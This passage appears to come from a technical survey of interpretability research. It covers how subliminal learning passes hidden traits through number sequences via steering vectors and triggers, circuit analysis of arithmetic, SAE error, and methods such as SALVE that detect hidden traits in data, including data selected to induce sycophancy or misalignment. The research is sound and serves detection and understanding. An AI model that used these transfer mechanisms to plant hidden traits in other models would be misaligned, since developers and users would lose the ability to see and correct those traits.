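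The same approach worked in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B. A strong enough vector can make a model name an animal in reply to anything, including a question about its least favourite animal. For these two models, Blank and colleagues therefore counted only vector strengths at which the animal came up in fewer than 10% of answers to questions about the least favourite animal.

Tang and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the strength of the teacher's own preference, can predict transfer just as well as the effect of the teacher's vector. Across 102 Pythia-160M teachers, all fine-tuned to prefer dogs but with different settings, transfer correlated strongly with both the teacher's preference (0.859) and the vector's effect (0.796). Once they had accounted for the teacher's preference, the vector's effect explained only another 0.3 percentage points of the variation in transfer.

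This doesn't refute the vector account. Tang and colleagues compared teachers with the same trait, while Blank and colleagues compared different traits, and a teacher that has learned a preference more strongly should have a more effective vector. But it means that a correlation between a vector's effect and transfer is weak evidence that the vector causes the transfer, and the removal tests are better evidence.

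### Where the student adds the vector

A student's preference can depend on how the conversation begins, whereas a steering vector normally applies to every text. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students with the default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and then varied the prompt at test time. In the setting with the strongest cat preference, the student named cats in 39.0% of its answers under the Qwen prompt, 2.6% with an empty prompt and 1.0% under a prompt that called it ChatGPT.

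The most effective prompt varied by animal. When Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT prompt for both training and testing, a preference for wolves reached 97.9%, compared with at most 50.4% under the Qwen prompt. Preferences for cats and owls did not transfer under the ChatGPT prompt.

To find out where the trait arises, the researchers switched the LoRA changes on and off at individual token positions. Most of the preference for cats and eagles remained when the changes were on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and nearly all of it disappeared when they were on everywhere except at "Qwen". LoRA changes to the MLPs in the first half of the layers were enough, as long as they were on at "Qwen".

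Language models often use early MLPs to add facts about a name when they process it. Nief and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposes this mechanism to associate "Qwen" with a love of cats. The name isn't essential, since some preferences still transferred with an empty system prompt. In that case, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat, and it disappeared when the researchers removed those tokens too.

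They also copied the early MLP outputs from a student under the Qwen prompt into the original model under the ChatGPT prompt. This reproduced the preference at many token positions but not at the last position before the answer, so later attention layers seem to be needed to carry the signal forward. Together with the results of Blank and colleagues, this suggests that the student learns a vector and a trigger for adding it.

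A further test looked at the LoRA weights themselves. Any LoRA addition BA can be written as a sum of simple parts, called its singular value decomposition:

BA = σ₁ p₁ q₁ᵀ + σ₂ p₂ q₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction q, an output direction p and a size σ, and the parts are ordered from largest to smallest. For an input x, the first part adds σ₁ (q₁ · x) p₁, which is the fixed vector p₁ scaled by σ₁ and by how well x matches q₁. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64 the first part alone reproduced most of the preference. The later parts were not much smaller, so most of what the student learned had little to do with the trait.

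### Whether transfer needs low rank

The rank of a LoRA addition is the maximum number of such parts. Nief and colleagues found that as rank increased, transfer first rose and then fell. The table shows how often students named the target animal with the Qwen prompt in both training and testing. Before training, the model named cats 9.5% of the time and owls 1.3%.

| LoRA rank | Cats | Owls |
|---|---|---|
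| 2 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% |
| 16 | 29.8% | 17.3% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights directly, produced no transfer. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* shows that transfer rose and then fell with rank because every rank was trained at the same learning rate. The lowest ranks hardly learn the trait without a much higher rate. With the best rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased to 256. On 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%.

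More data removed most of this difference. With 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly at every rank and with full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. After 40 passes through 10,000 sequences, higher-rank students still had a weaker preference than those trained on 25,800 different sequences for two passes.

According to the researchers, a student can fit its data either by memorising the individual sequences or by learning the general bias behind them, which here includes the preference for cats. A low-rank student has less capacity to memorise, and a large dataset is harder to memorise. Consistent with this, a penalty that kept the LoRA weights small made a rank-256 student acquire the preference from only 10,000 sequences, about as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 student or more strongly.

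*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found transfer at high ranks in Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. After training on 100,000 number sequences, students with rank 8 were on average about 48 times as likely as the original model to give the trait answer, and students with rank 256 were about 31 times as likely. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that preferred cats also answered "cat" more often than the original model did.

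### Whether transfer needs an adaptive optimizer

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far, while Adam moves both by about the same amount.

Blank and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similar training loss. On average, the gradients from the teacher's numbers pointed slightly towards the teacher's vector, but a few LoRA weights had such large gradients that they dominated the updates. When they froze the tenth of the weights with the smallest Adam step sizes and used one common step size for the rest, the preference transferred. Adam seems to help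 mainly by limiting updates to the few weights with very large gradients.

Other studies obtained transfer without Adam. Nief and colleagues reported that plain gradient descent worked about as well in Qwen, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the same settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, plain gradient descent produced transfer with 100,000 different sequences but not with 10,000 sequences repeated for the same number of steps. An adaptive optimizer did produce transfer with the repeated data.

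Tang and colleagues tested both conditions together in Pythia-160M. They trained students on 10,000 sequences from teachers that preferred dogs or lions, and tried a range of learning rates for each method.

| Weights trained | Adaptive optimizer | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Transfer | Transfer, at least as strong |
| All weights | No transfer at any of eight learning rates | Transfer, but weaker than with LoRA |

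With LoRA, plain gradient descent needed a learning rate several hundred times higher than the adaptive optimizer did, so a study limited to ordinary rates would have missed the effect. Full fine-tuning with the adaptive optimizer transferred nothing, even at a learning rate that harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text at least as much as plain gradient descent did at its best rate, so the failure was not due to too little change in the model.

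The successful students' loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 (in natural-log units), so the probability they gave to the correct token fell to between about 1/3 and 1/55 of its former value. These results show that transfer is possible without LoRA or an adaptive optimizer, but not that it is likely in a model that remains useful.

Most of the disagreement therefore concerns how easily the trait transfers. None of these four studies obtained transfer from full fine-tuning with an adaptive optimizer on about 10,000 sequences from a prompted or fine-tuned teacher. The result changed with more data in Qwen and with a different optimizer in Pythia. The conflict over plain gradient descent with LoRA in Qwen is still unresolved.

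Results on Llama 3.1 8B also show the risk of relying on one set of training choices. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in this model, while *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports students that named the target animal nearly 100% of the time. The latter study used three times as many sequences and searched for suitable training settings.

### Representation alignment in the digit network

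The vector account does not extend to the small network that learns to recognise digits from noise. Adding a fixed vector to a layer is the same as changing the layer's biases, the constants it adds to its outputs. When Blank and colleagues trained only the biases of a student network, its accuracy stayed close to 10%, the level expected from guessing.

Chauhan and Shah used a digit network with no biases, and digit recognition still transferred. They attribute this to representation alignment, in which the student's hidden layers come to represent images the way the teacher's do as the student learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs.

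Freezing parts of the student supports this. Accuracy was 42.3% with all weights trainable, 38.2% with the output layer frozen and 15.2% with the input layer frozen, so the learning happens mostly in the input layer. The output layer hardly needs to change, but it must be shared. In separate runs, giving the output layer new random weights reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%.

Chauhan and Shah also trained students on the averaged outputs of several teachers with different starting weights. The average contained about as much information about the digits as one teacher's outputs. But accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five, because the student could not align with several incompatible teachers at once.

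To measure alignment, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

X and Y hold the two networks' hidden values, with one row per image and each column shifted to an average of zero. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two networks represent the images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. As Chauhan and Shah moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 steps, CKA and the student's accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98.

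This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities depend on the distance between the starting weights, and any measure that falls smoothly with that distance would correlate with accuracy. The threshold also varied between experiments. Here, accuracy had fallen halfway at a CKA of about 0.85, but when a high learning rate had moved the teacher too far from its starting weights, accuracy was already at chance at a CKA of 0.89. CKA also ignores rotations of the hidden values, but a shared output layer would produce the wrong outputs from rotated values, so a high CKA doesn't guarantee transfer. The freezing experiments are better evidence for the account.

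Chauhan and Shah limit their claims about the mechanism to this small network. Recognising digits requires a different internal change for each image, whereas a language model's preference for cats can come largely from adding the same vector every time.

### Accidental links and the evidence from noise

Blank and colleagues describe a vector's side effects on numbers as specific to the model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* tests whether such links are accidents of the weights or weak associations learned from text, such as one between cats and the number nine because of their proverbial nine lives. The researchers added random noise to the weights:

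W ← W + σ · s · ε

Here s is the standard deviation of the weights in the matrix W, ε is a matrix of random numbers, and σ is 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The noise should weaken learned associations but also create new accidental links, which both models would share.

The noise strengthened transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. The result held across ten random seeds, and the noise on its own hardly changed the models' preferences. This is good evidence that accidental links can carry a trait, but it doesn't show that they carry all of it in an ordinary model, because noise could also make a model easier to influence in other ways.

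Another result from the same work conflicts with the vector account. The researchers compared students of prompted teachers with students of teachers steered by a vector. With a steered teacher, the student's internal change closely matched the teacher's vector and peaked at the layer where they had added it. With a prompted teacher, they found no such match at any layer, although the preference transferred at least about as well. They also tried to learn a steering vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers, but this failed.

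The results may conflict partly because the two groups defined the vector differently. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of a prompt such as "You love cats" while asking the model for numbers. The noise study used prompts such as "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average over 55 animals, which gives a vector for the topic of cats rather than for loving them. A student could match the first vector without matching the second.

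The definition does not explain why learning a vector directly from the numbers failed, since that method needs no vector in advance. The two groups also used different models for their main experiments and measured the students' changes at different token positions. How widely the single-vector account holds for prompted teachers remains uncertain until someone applies both methods to the same students.

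### A short answer about location but not about content

For Qwen students trained with LoRA, the part that produces the trait is largely compact. A rank-8 addition to all of Qwen2.5-7B's attention and MLP matrices has about 20 million trainable numbers, while the student's vector has 3,584. As with circuits, whether one vector is a good explanation depends on how much of the trait it must account for. It is good enough if the threshold is half, but the experiments do not show that it could account for 90%.

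It is also unclear whether the answer holds for other training methods, because the removal tests used students trained with LoRA. When full fine-tuning transferred a preference from a large dataset, the weight changes did not appear to be concentrated in a few directions. This doesn't rule out a single vector in the residual stream, because a complicated change in the weights can have a simple effect on the stream.

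The content of the numbers has no comparably short explanation. A researcher can find out which numbers the cat vector favours only by running the network, and the result holds only for that model, as with the influence of single numbers. Simple patterns sometimes appear, such as the bias towards larger or smaller numbers in the experiments with judges, but none gives a general rule for predicting the numbers from a vector.

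The results with random vectors suggest that there may be no such rule. Students also learned those vectors from numbers, although the vectors had no meaning that could have determined which numbers they made more likely. If the link between cats and a number such as 912 is equally accidental, the network's weights explain how the link works, but nothing about cats explains why the number is 912.

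## Circuit analysis when thousands of small contributions add up

Circuit analysis works well when a few parts of a network produce most of a behaviour. If thousands of parts each contribute a little, removing any few of them changes almost nothing, and a search for important parts finds none. Most behaviours that researchers have studied fall between these extremes. Some behaviours spread over many parts can still be described briefly, using a direction or a set of rules instead of a list of parts.

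### Finding a circuit

Researchers often find circuits by activation patching, which means running a model on one prompt while replacing part of its internal activity with activity recorded on another. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to study how four language models do arithmetic. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a problem that the model solves, such as "226 − 68 =", and another with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =".
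2. Run the model on the second problem and record the output of every attention head and MLP.
3. Run the model on the first problem, but replace one component's output with the recorded one. Measure how much the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises.
4. Repeat this for every component and many pairs of problems, and keep the components with the largest effects.
5. Replace the output of all other components with their average values, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

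In Llama 3 8B, the circuit consisted of most of the MLPs and a few attention heads that copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position. Its average faithfulness was 0.96. This score compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even if a wrong number sometimes has a slightly higher logit.

### Ten large contributions or a thousand small ones

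Suppose a model's logit for the right answer is 2.0 higher than its logit for a wrong one. If these are the only two options, the model gives the right answer a probability of 88%. Suppose also that this difference is the sum of the components' contributions. The table compares two networks that behave identically.

| | Ten large contributions | A thousand small contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the 2.0 | 10 × 0.18, plus 0.2 from all other components | 1,000 × 0.002 |
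| Logit difference without the top ten | 0.2 | 1.98 |
| Share of the difference lost | 90% | 1% |
| Probability of the right answer afterwards | 55% | 88% |
| Components needed for 90% of the difference | 10 | 900 |

Circuit analysis explains the first network with ten components. In the second network, the smallest circuit that reaches the same threshold contains 90% of the contributing components, so listing them barely shortens the description.

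Small contributions are also hard to measure. If a component's effect averages 0.002 but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, a test on 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.005, more than twice the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 2,500 prompts. With fewer prompts, the ranking in step 4 would mostly reflect chance.

### Diffuse in location, compact in direction

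The thousand contributions can still form one readable direction, because every component adds its output to the same residual stream. Let u be a unit vector, and suppose that moving the final vector by 1 along u raises the logit difference by 1. Each component writes a vector that extends 0.002 along u and 0.02 in a random direction perpendicular to u. That vector's cosine similarity with u is only about 0.1, so no single output looks closely related to the answer.

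In the sum, the parts along u add up to

1,000 × 0.002 = 2.0

while the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about

√1,000 × 0.02 ≈ 0.63

The summed vector therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with u. Removing its component along u eliminates the whole logit difference, while removing any ten of the thousand parts changes the difference by 1%.

A behaviour can therefore be diffuse in location without being diffuse in direction. The student's steering vector in subliminal learning is a real example.

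Such a direction always exists at the very end of the network, because a logit difference is the inner product of the final vector with the difference between two output embeddings. Finding one there therefore explains nothing. A direction is informative if it appears in an earlier layer and works for many prompts. If the small contributions point in different directions on different prompts, as they seem to in the network that recognises digits, the behaviour is diffuse in both senses.

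In measurements on real predictions, the number of parts also depends on the test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counts single MLP neurons and attention channels as components. A median of 53 components carried 90% of the predicted token's logit, the model could not lose 13 of those without changing its prediction, and a set of eight was enough to produce the same token. In one example, 42 of the model's 46,080 components carried 90% of the logit, but removing just one first-layer component changed the prediction. These numbers are far below a thousand, but they describe one prediction at a time, and a behaviour that covers many prompts may use different components for each.

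### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is one example. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons per layer of Llama 3 8B, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. That is about 3,200 neurons across the 16 layers involved for each of the four operations. About 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for any other.

Many of these neurons follow a simple partial rule, which the researchers call a heuristic. One neuron is active for subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to a remainder after division.

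No such rule gives the answer alone, but several can single it out. Suppose that four rules each add 1 to the logits of the numbers they favour:

- results from 150 to 180
- even results
- results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5
- results from 140 to 160

For 226 − 68, the first three rules favour 158, 168 and 178 equally. The fourth adds 1 to 158 but not to the other two, so 158 wins with a score of 4. Without the rule for even numbers, 153 would tie with 158.

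Nikankin and colleagues' automatic procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. Disabling all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The model usually still answered correctly without one rule because other rules supported the right answer.

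The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable rule neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons together raised the correct answer's logit slightly less.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single algorithm instead. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the first two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also analysed. They found that the models represent a number a approximately as a mixture of nine values:

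a, and cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value places numbers along a line and the others place them around circles, so together they form a kind of helix. The models add two numbers by combining the numbers' helices into the helix of the sum, much as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's internal vector for a number with the helix's approximation of it. For addition, the helix restored up to 7.21 of the correct answer's logit, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a standard approximation of the same size. The standard approximation did better for multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so the helix leaves out something that GPT-J uses for these tasks.

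The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that favours even results needs information about whether a number is even, which the circle with T = 2 represents directly. On this reading, addition is spread over thousands of neurons but uses a space with about nine dimensions. But the Clock algorithm gives the right answer to every problem, while GPT-J solved only 80.5% of them. The algorithm alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-J's errors, which the partial rules begin to explain.

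In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the same neurons do arithmetic in equations, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format in three Llama 3 models. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell when they included lower-ranked ones, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons.

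They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, which shows that these neurons can produce the right answer in every format. The result is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the copied activity may already have contained the answer worked out in the successful run.

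### Later layers that offset an ablation

The arithmetic of ten or a thousand contributions assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, but in real models the others often change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's effect in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

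In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there contributes 1.0 directly, ablating it lowers the logit by only about 0.3, so a ranking based on ablation understates its importance by a factor of about three.

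A search that ablates one component at a time can also miss backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, which include eight known backups for the Mary-and-John task. When heads were ablated one by one, a random backup had only a 60% chance of ranking above a random other head, compared with 50% for guessing. That chance rose to 94% when the three main heads for the task were already missing.

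Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that much of this compensation is ordinary computation, rather than later layers detecting damage and reacting to it, as the earlier term "self-repair" implied. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly undo each other's output even when nothing has been ablated. In five of seven model families, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition. In OLMo models, the pattern was absent early in training and grew during pretraining. It did not appear in GPT-2 or Phi models, so it cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

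Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for the response. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In Llama 3 8B, a single neuron carried 53% of the verdict, and in each of the others a pair of neurons carried 54 to 57%. The researchers then changed the strength λ of these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

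contribution = own part + γλ

A component with a negative γ offsets the signal. Suppose it contributes 0.5 without the signal and its γ is −1.5. In the normal model it contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, so it works against the verdict. When a researcher removes the signal, it contributes +0.5. The change of 1.5 looks like a repair, but it occurs only because the component no longer has a signal to offset.

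Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, although an earlier study had concluded that it was too noisy to have one. Their evidence covers one task and components chosen for weights linked to words about truth and falsehood. The formula also held for seven of ten heads in the Mary-and-John circuit.

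If the formula holds more widely, compensation makes circuits harder to find but still possible to describe. A researcher would need to report both the contributions and the slopes that link them, and that description grows quickly with the number of components. A behaviour made of a thousand small contributions could have up to half a million such links.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers can also build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of from neurons and heads. The circuit then has to include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra, unlabelled component. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) sometimes attributed the whole of an effect under study to this error.

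*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. The predictable part shrank as SAEs became wider, which suggests that it includes features the smaller SAEs had not learned. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as SAEs became wider at a given sparsity, so a larger SAE may never remove it.

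A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither can be ignored as noise.

The usual score can hide how large the error is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a few extremely large values can place nearly all the variance of the activations along one direction. Suppose that this direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance and an SAE reproduces it perfectly, but misses a third of everything else. The unexplained share is then

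0.001 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0003

and the SAE scores 99.97%. This is close to what happened in Qwen2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models tested, they missed 12 to 33%.

The same direction distorts rankings of features by importance. An SAE can build it from several features whose other parts cancel. Ablating one of them leaves the others' extra parts uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature seem important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from another seed. This qualifies the earlier finding that important features are more stable, which still holds weakly across the whole dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in the affected models. Some of the apparent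 instability therefore came from the method and could be fixed fairly simply, but a substantial part of the activations remained unexplained.

### Whether complex systems resist reduction

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott see such results as signs of a mistaken goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. Such complex systems have huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections, and scientists usually understand them through higher-level patterns.

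They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp is probably too short to capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough, the model itself could presumably be much smaller. A summary can cover typical cases but will leave out the unusual ones, where safety failures often occur. They also cite a circuit study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The study took months, and the components it identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

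The length argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against one of a single behaviour, because a network that does millions of things can do one of them simply. For example, refusal of dangerous requests depends largely on one direction, though the rest of the model may still be needed. The objection about format also depends on the case, since Naganna and colleagues found a shared core of arithmetic neurons in three quite different formats.

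The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 can be wrong about the prompts that matter most, and an average score does not show which prompts it gets wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support some study of a model's internals. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change behaviour. This approach works when a behaviour is spread across many parts of the model but can be captured by a few directions in its activation space. The disagreement is therefore partly about which level of the model to study.

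Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the search for mechanisms with their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. A network generalises if it does well on data it has not seen, which it can do only by picking up regularities in its training data. Regularities also make short descriptions possible. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements.

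Ayonrinde and Jaburi state several limits of the principle. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if it were false. The principle concerns algorithms that generalise, and a network trained on random data may only memorise. They also accept that models may sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics, and explaining these need not reveal anything interesting about generalisation. Even a short algorithm could use concepts that people find unfamiliar.

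These limits matter for accidental behaviours. The wrong word that a glitch token produces and a chance link between cats and a particular number do not help a model predict new text, so the principle gives no reason to expect a short explanation of either.

Another objection comes from multiple realizability, the idea that many different structures can carry out the same function. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) made the argument influential. Coins, banknotes and cheques can all serve as money, so a law of economics does not translate into a law about metal or paper. Similarly, networks can perform modular addition with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, so describing one network's neurons does not explain modular addition in general.

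The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that even if different kinds of structure can produce the same state, local reductions are still possible, meaning a separate explanation for each kind of structure. A researcher can explain how one network adds numbers without claiming that all networks do it that way. This is enough for repairing or monitoring a particular model, but each new model needs its own analysis. Even within a single network, several circuits can fit the same behaviour, a further problem called non-identifiability.

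### Explanations without a circuit

If a list of components is too long to be useful, researchers can instead explain how training produced the behaviour. This has worked well for glitch tokens, where missing training data explains the failure, and for small networks that learn modular addition, where the starting values explain which frequencies the network ends up using. Explanations for larger models are less complete. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that the partial rules built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the rules that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all the rules present, and the researchers found no sign that the model had earlier used a different method. These findings do not explain why training produced these rules rather than others.

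A related approach attributes a behaviour to the training examples that most encouraged it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated this influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential examples were more often related to the prompt by their meaning than by shared words. The influence was typically spread over many examples, so a behaviour can have many small causes in the training data as well as in the network. Attribution can still be useful, because researchers can act on many small influences together. For example, masking numbers by their influence scores created a preference for elephants, although no small group of numbers was responsible.

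The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has proposed a more radical alternative called heuristic arguments, set out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). A heuristic argument estimates a property of a network from its weights without identifying parts that people can understand. The estimate starts from the assumption that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and it changes whenever someone points out a correlation. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong.

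The thousand small contributions show how this could work. Suppose that each one averages 0.002 over all prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If they are independent, their sum has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of

√1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.32

The model prefers the wrong answer when the sum falls below zero, which is more than six standard deviations below the mean. If the sum is normally distributed, this would happen on fewer than one in a billion prompts. If every pair of contributions instead has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 3.2, and the model prefers the wrong answer about 26% of the time. The estimate doesn't describe what any component does, but it depends heavily on how the contributions vary together, so the difficult part is finding the correlations that matter.

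So far, the method has produced more theory than results on large models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small transformers produce outputs too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. One group of methods, similar in approach to a heuristic argument, fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. These methods did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having favoured them.

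## Predicting and detecting a trait without explaining its content

A developer can find out that a dataset carries a trait, and often which trait, without knowing why particular numbers carry it. Similarly, the glitch-token detectors described earlier find faulty tokens without explaining the wrong words those tokens produce. For subliminal learning, researchers have searched the training data for the teacher's prompt and have searched the student's weights for the trait itself. Both approaches work well on simple preferences but much less reliably in other cases, and neither shows how the student will behave in untested situations.

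### Recovering the teacher's prompt from the data

Since neither people nor language models could reliably spot the trait by reading Cloud and colleagues' data, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* uses the model's probabilities instead. If a teacher wrote its numbers under the system prompt "You love cats", the same model should on average give those numbers a higher probability under that prompt than under any other. With s* for the teacher's prompt and s for a candidate,

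average loss(s) = average loss(s*) + KL(p(s*) ‖ p(s))

where p(s) stands for the model's probabilities under prompt s. The KL divergence is never negative, so no candidate can do better than the teacher's own prompt. This assumes unlimited data sampled directly from the teacher, whereas a real dataset is finite and filtered. There are also far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the paper's method, SALVE, searches for a good one:

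1. Put 128 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in the place of the system prompt. Adjust them until the model, whose weights stay fixed, predicts the dataset well.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the soft prompt into words.
3. Build the answer sentence by sentence. In each round, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, test every draft as an ordinary system prompt on 256 training examples, and keep the four that predict them best.
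4. Return the draft with the lowest loss.

The researchers tested SALVE on numbers generated by Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, each of which took about 1.5 GPU hours. An earlier method that also has the model verbalise a soft prompt succeeded in 7 of 20, and seven other search methods never identified the animal. With SALVE's prompts, the original model chose the animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% for the teachers' real prompts and 5% for Qwen's default prompt.

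The researchers then diluted the data by replacing some of the 10,000 examples with random numbers or numbers from a teacher that had no preference. As the share of tainted data rose, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same point as students began to prefer it. The eagle data were an exception, because students often gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal, which hid the change in their preferences. In these mixtures, diluting the data enough to hide the trait from SALVE also stopped the data from passing the preference to students. A mixture of many kinds of text would be a harder test, since a single prompt may describe only the strongest effect of a dataset.

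SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector rather than a prompt, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the search rejected a draft that named the animal for one that fitted the data better. Some of the 22 successes are doubtful, because a run counted as a success if the animal's name appeared anywhere in the result. One prompt recovered from a dog-preferring teacher's data asked for a sentence containing the words dog, cat, owner, park and play, from which a reader could hardly have identified the preference for dogs without already knowing it.

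The method also worked on ordinary text selected to make models sycophantic or misaligned. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change behaviour, and a second model judged the guesses. On average, it judged at least one guess right 65% of the time for sycophancy, 75% for misalignment, and almost never for randomly selected data. The recovered prompts contained invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattering people.

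### Reading the trait from the student's weights

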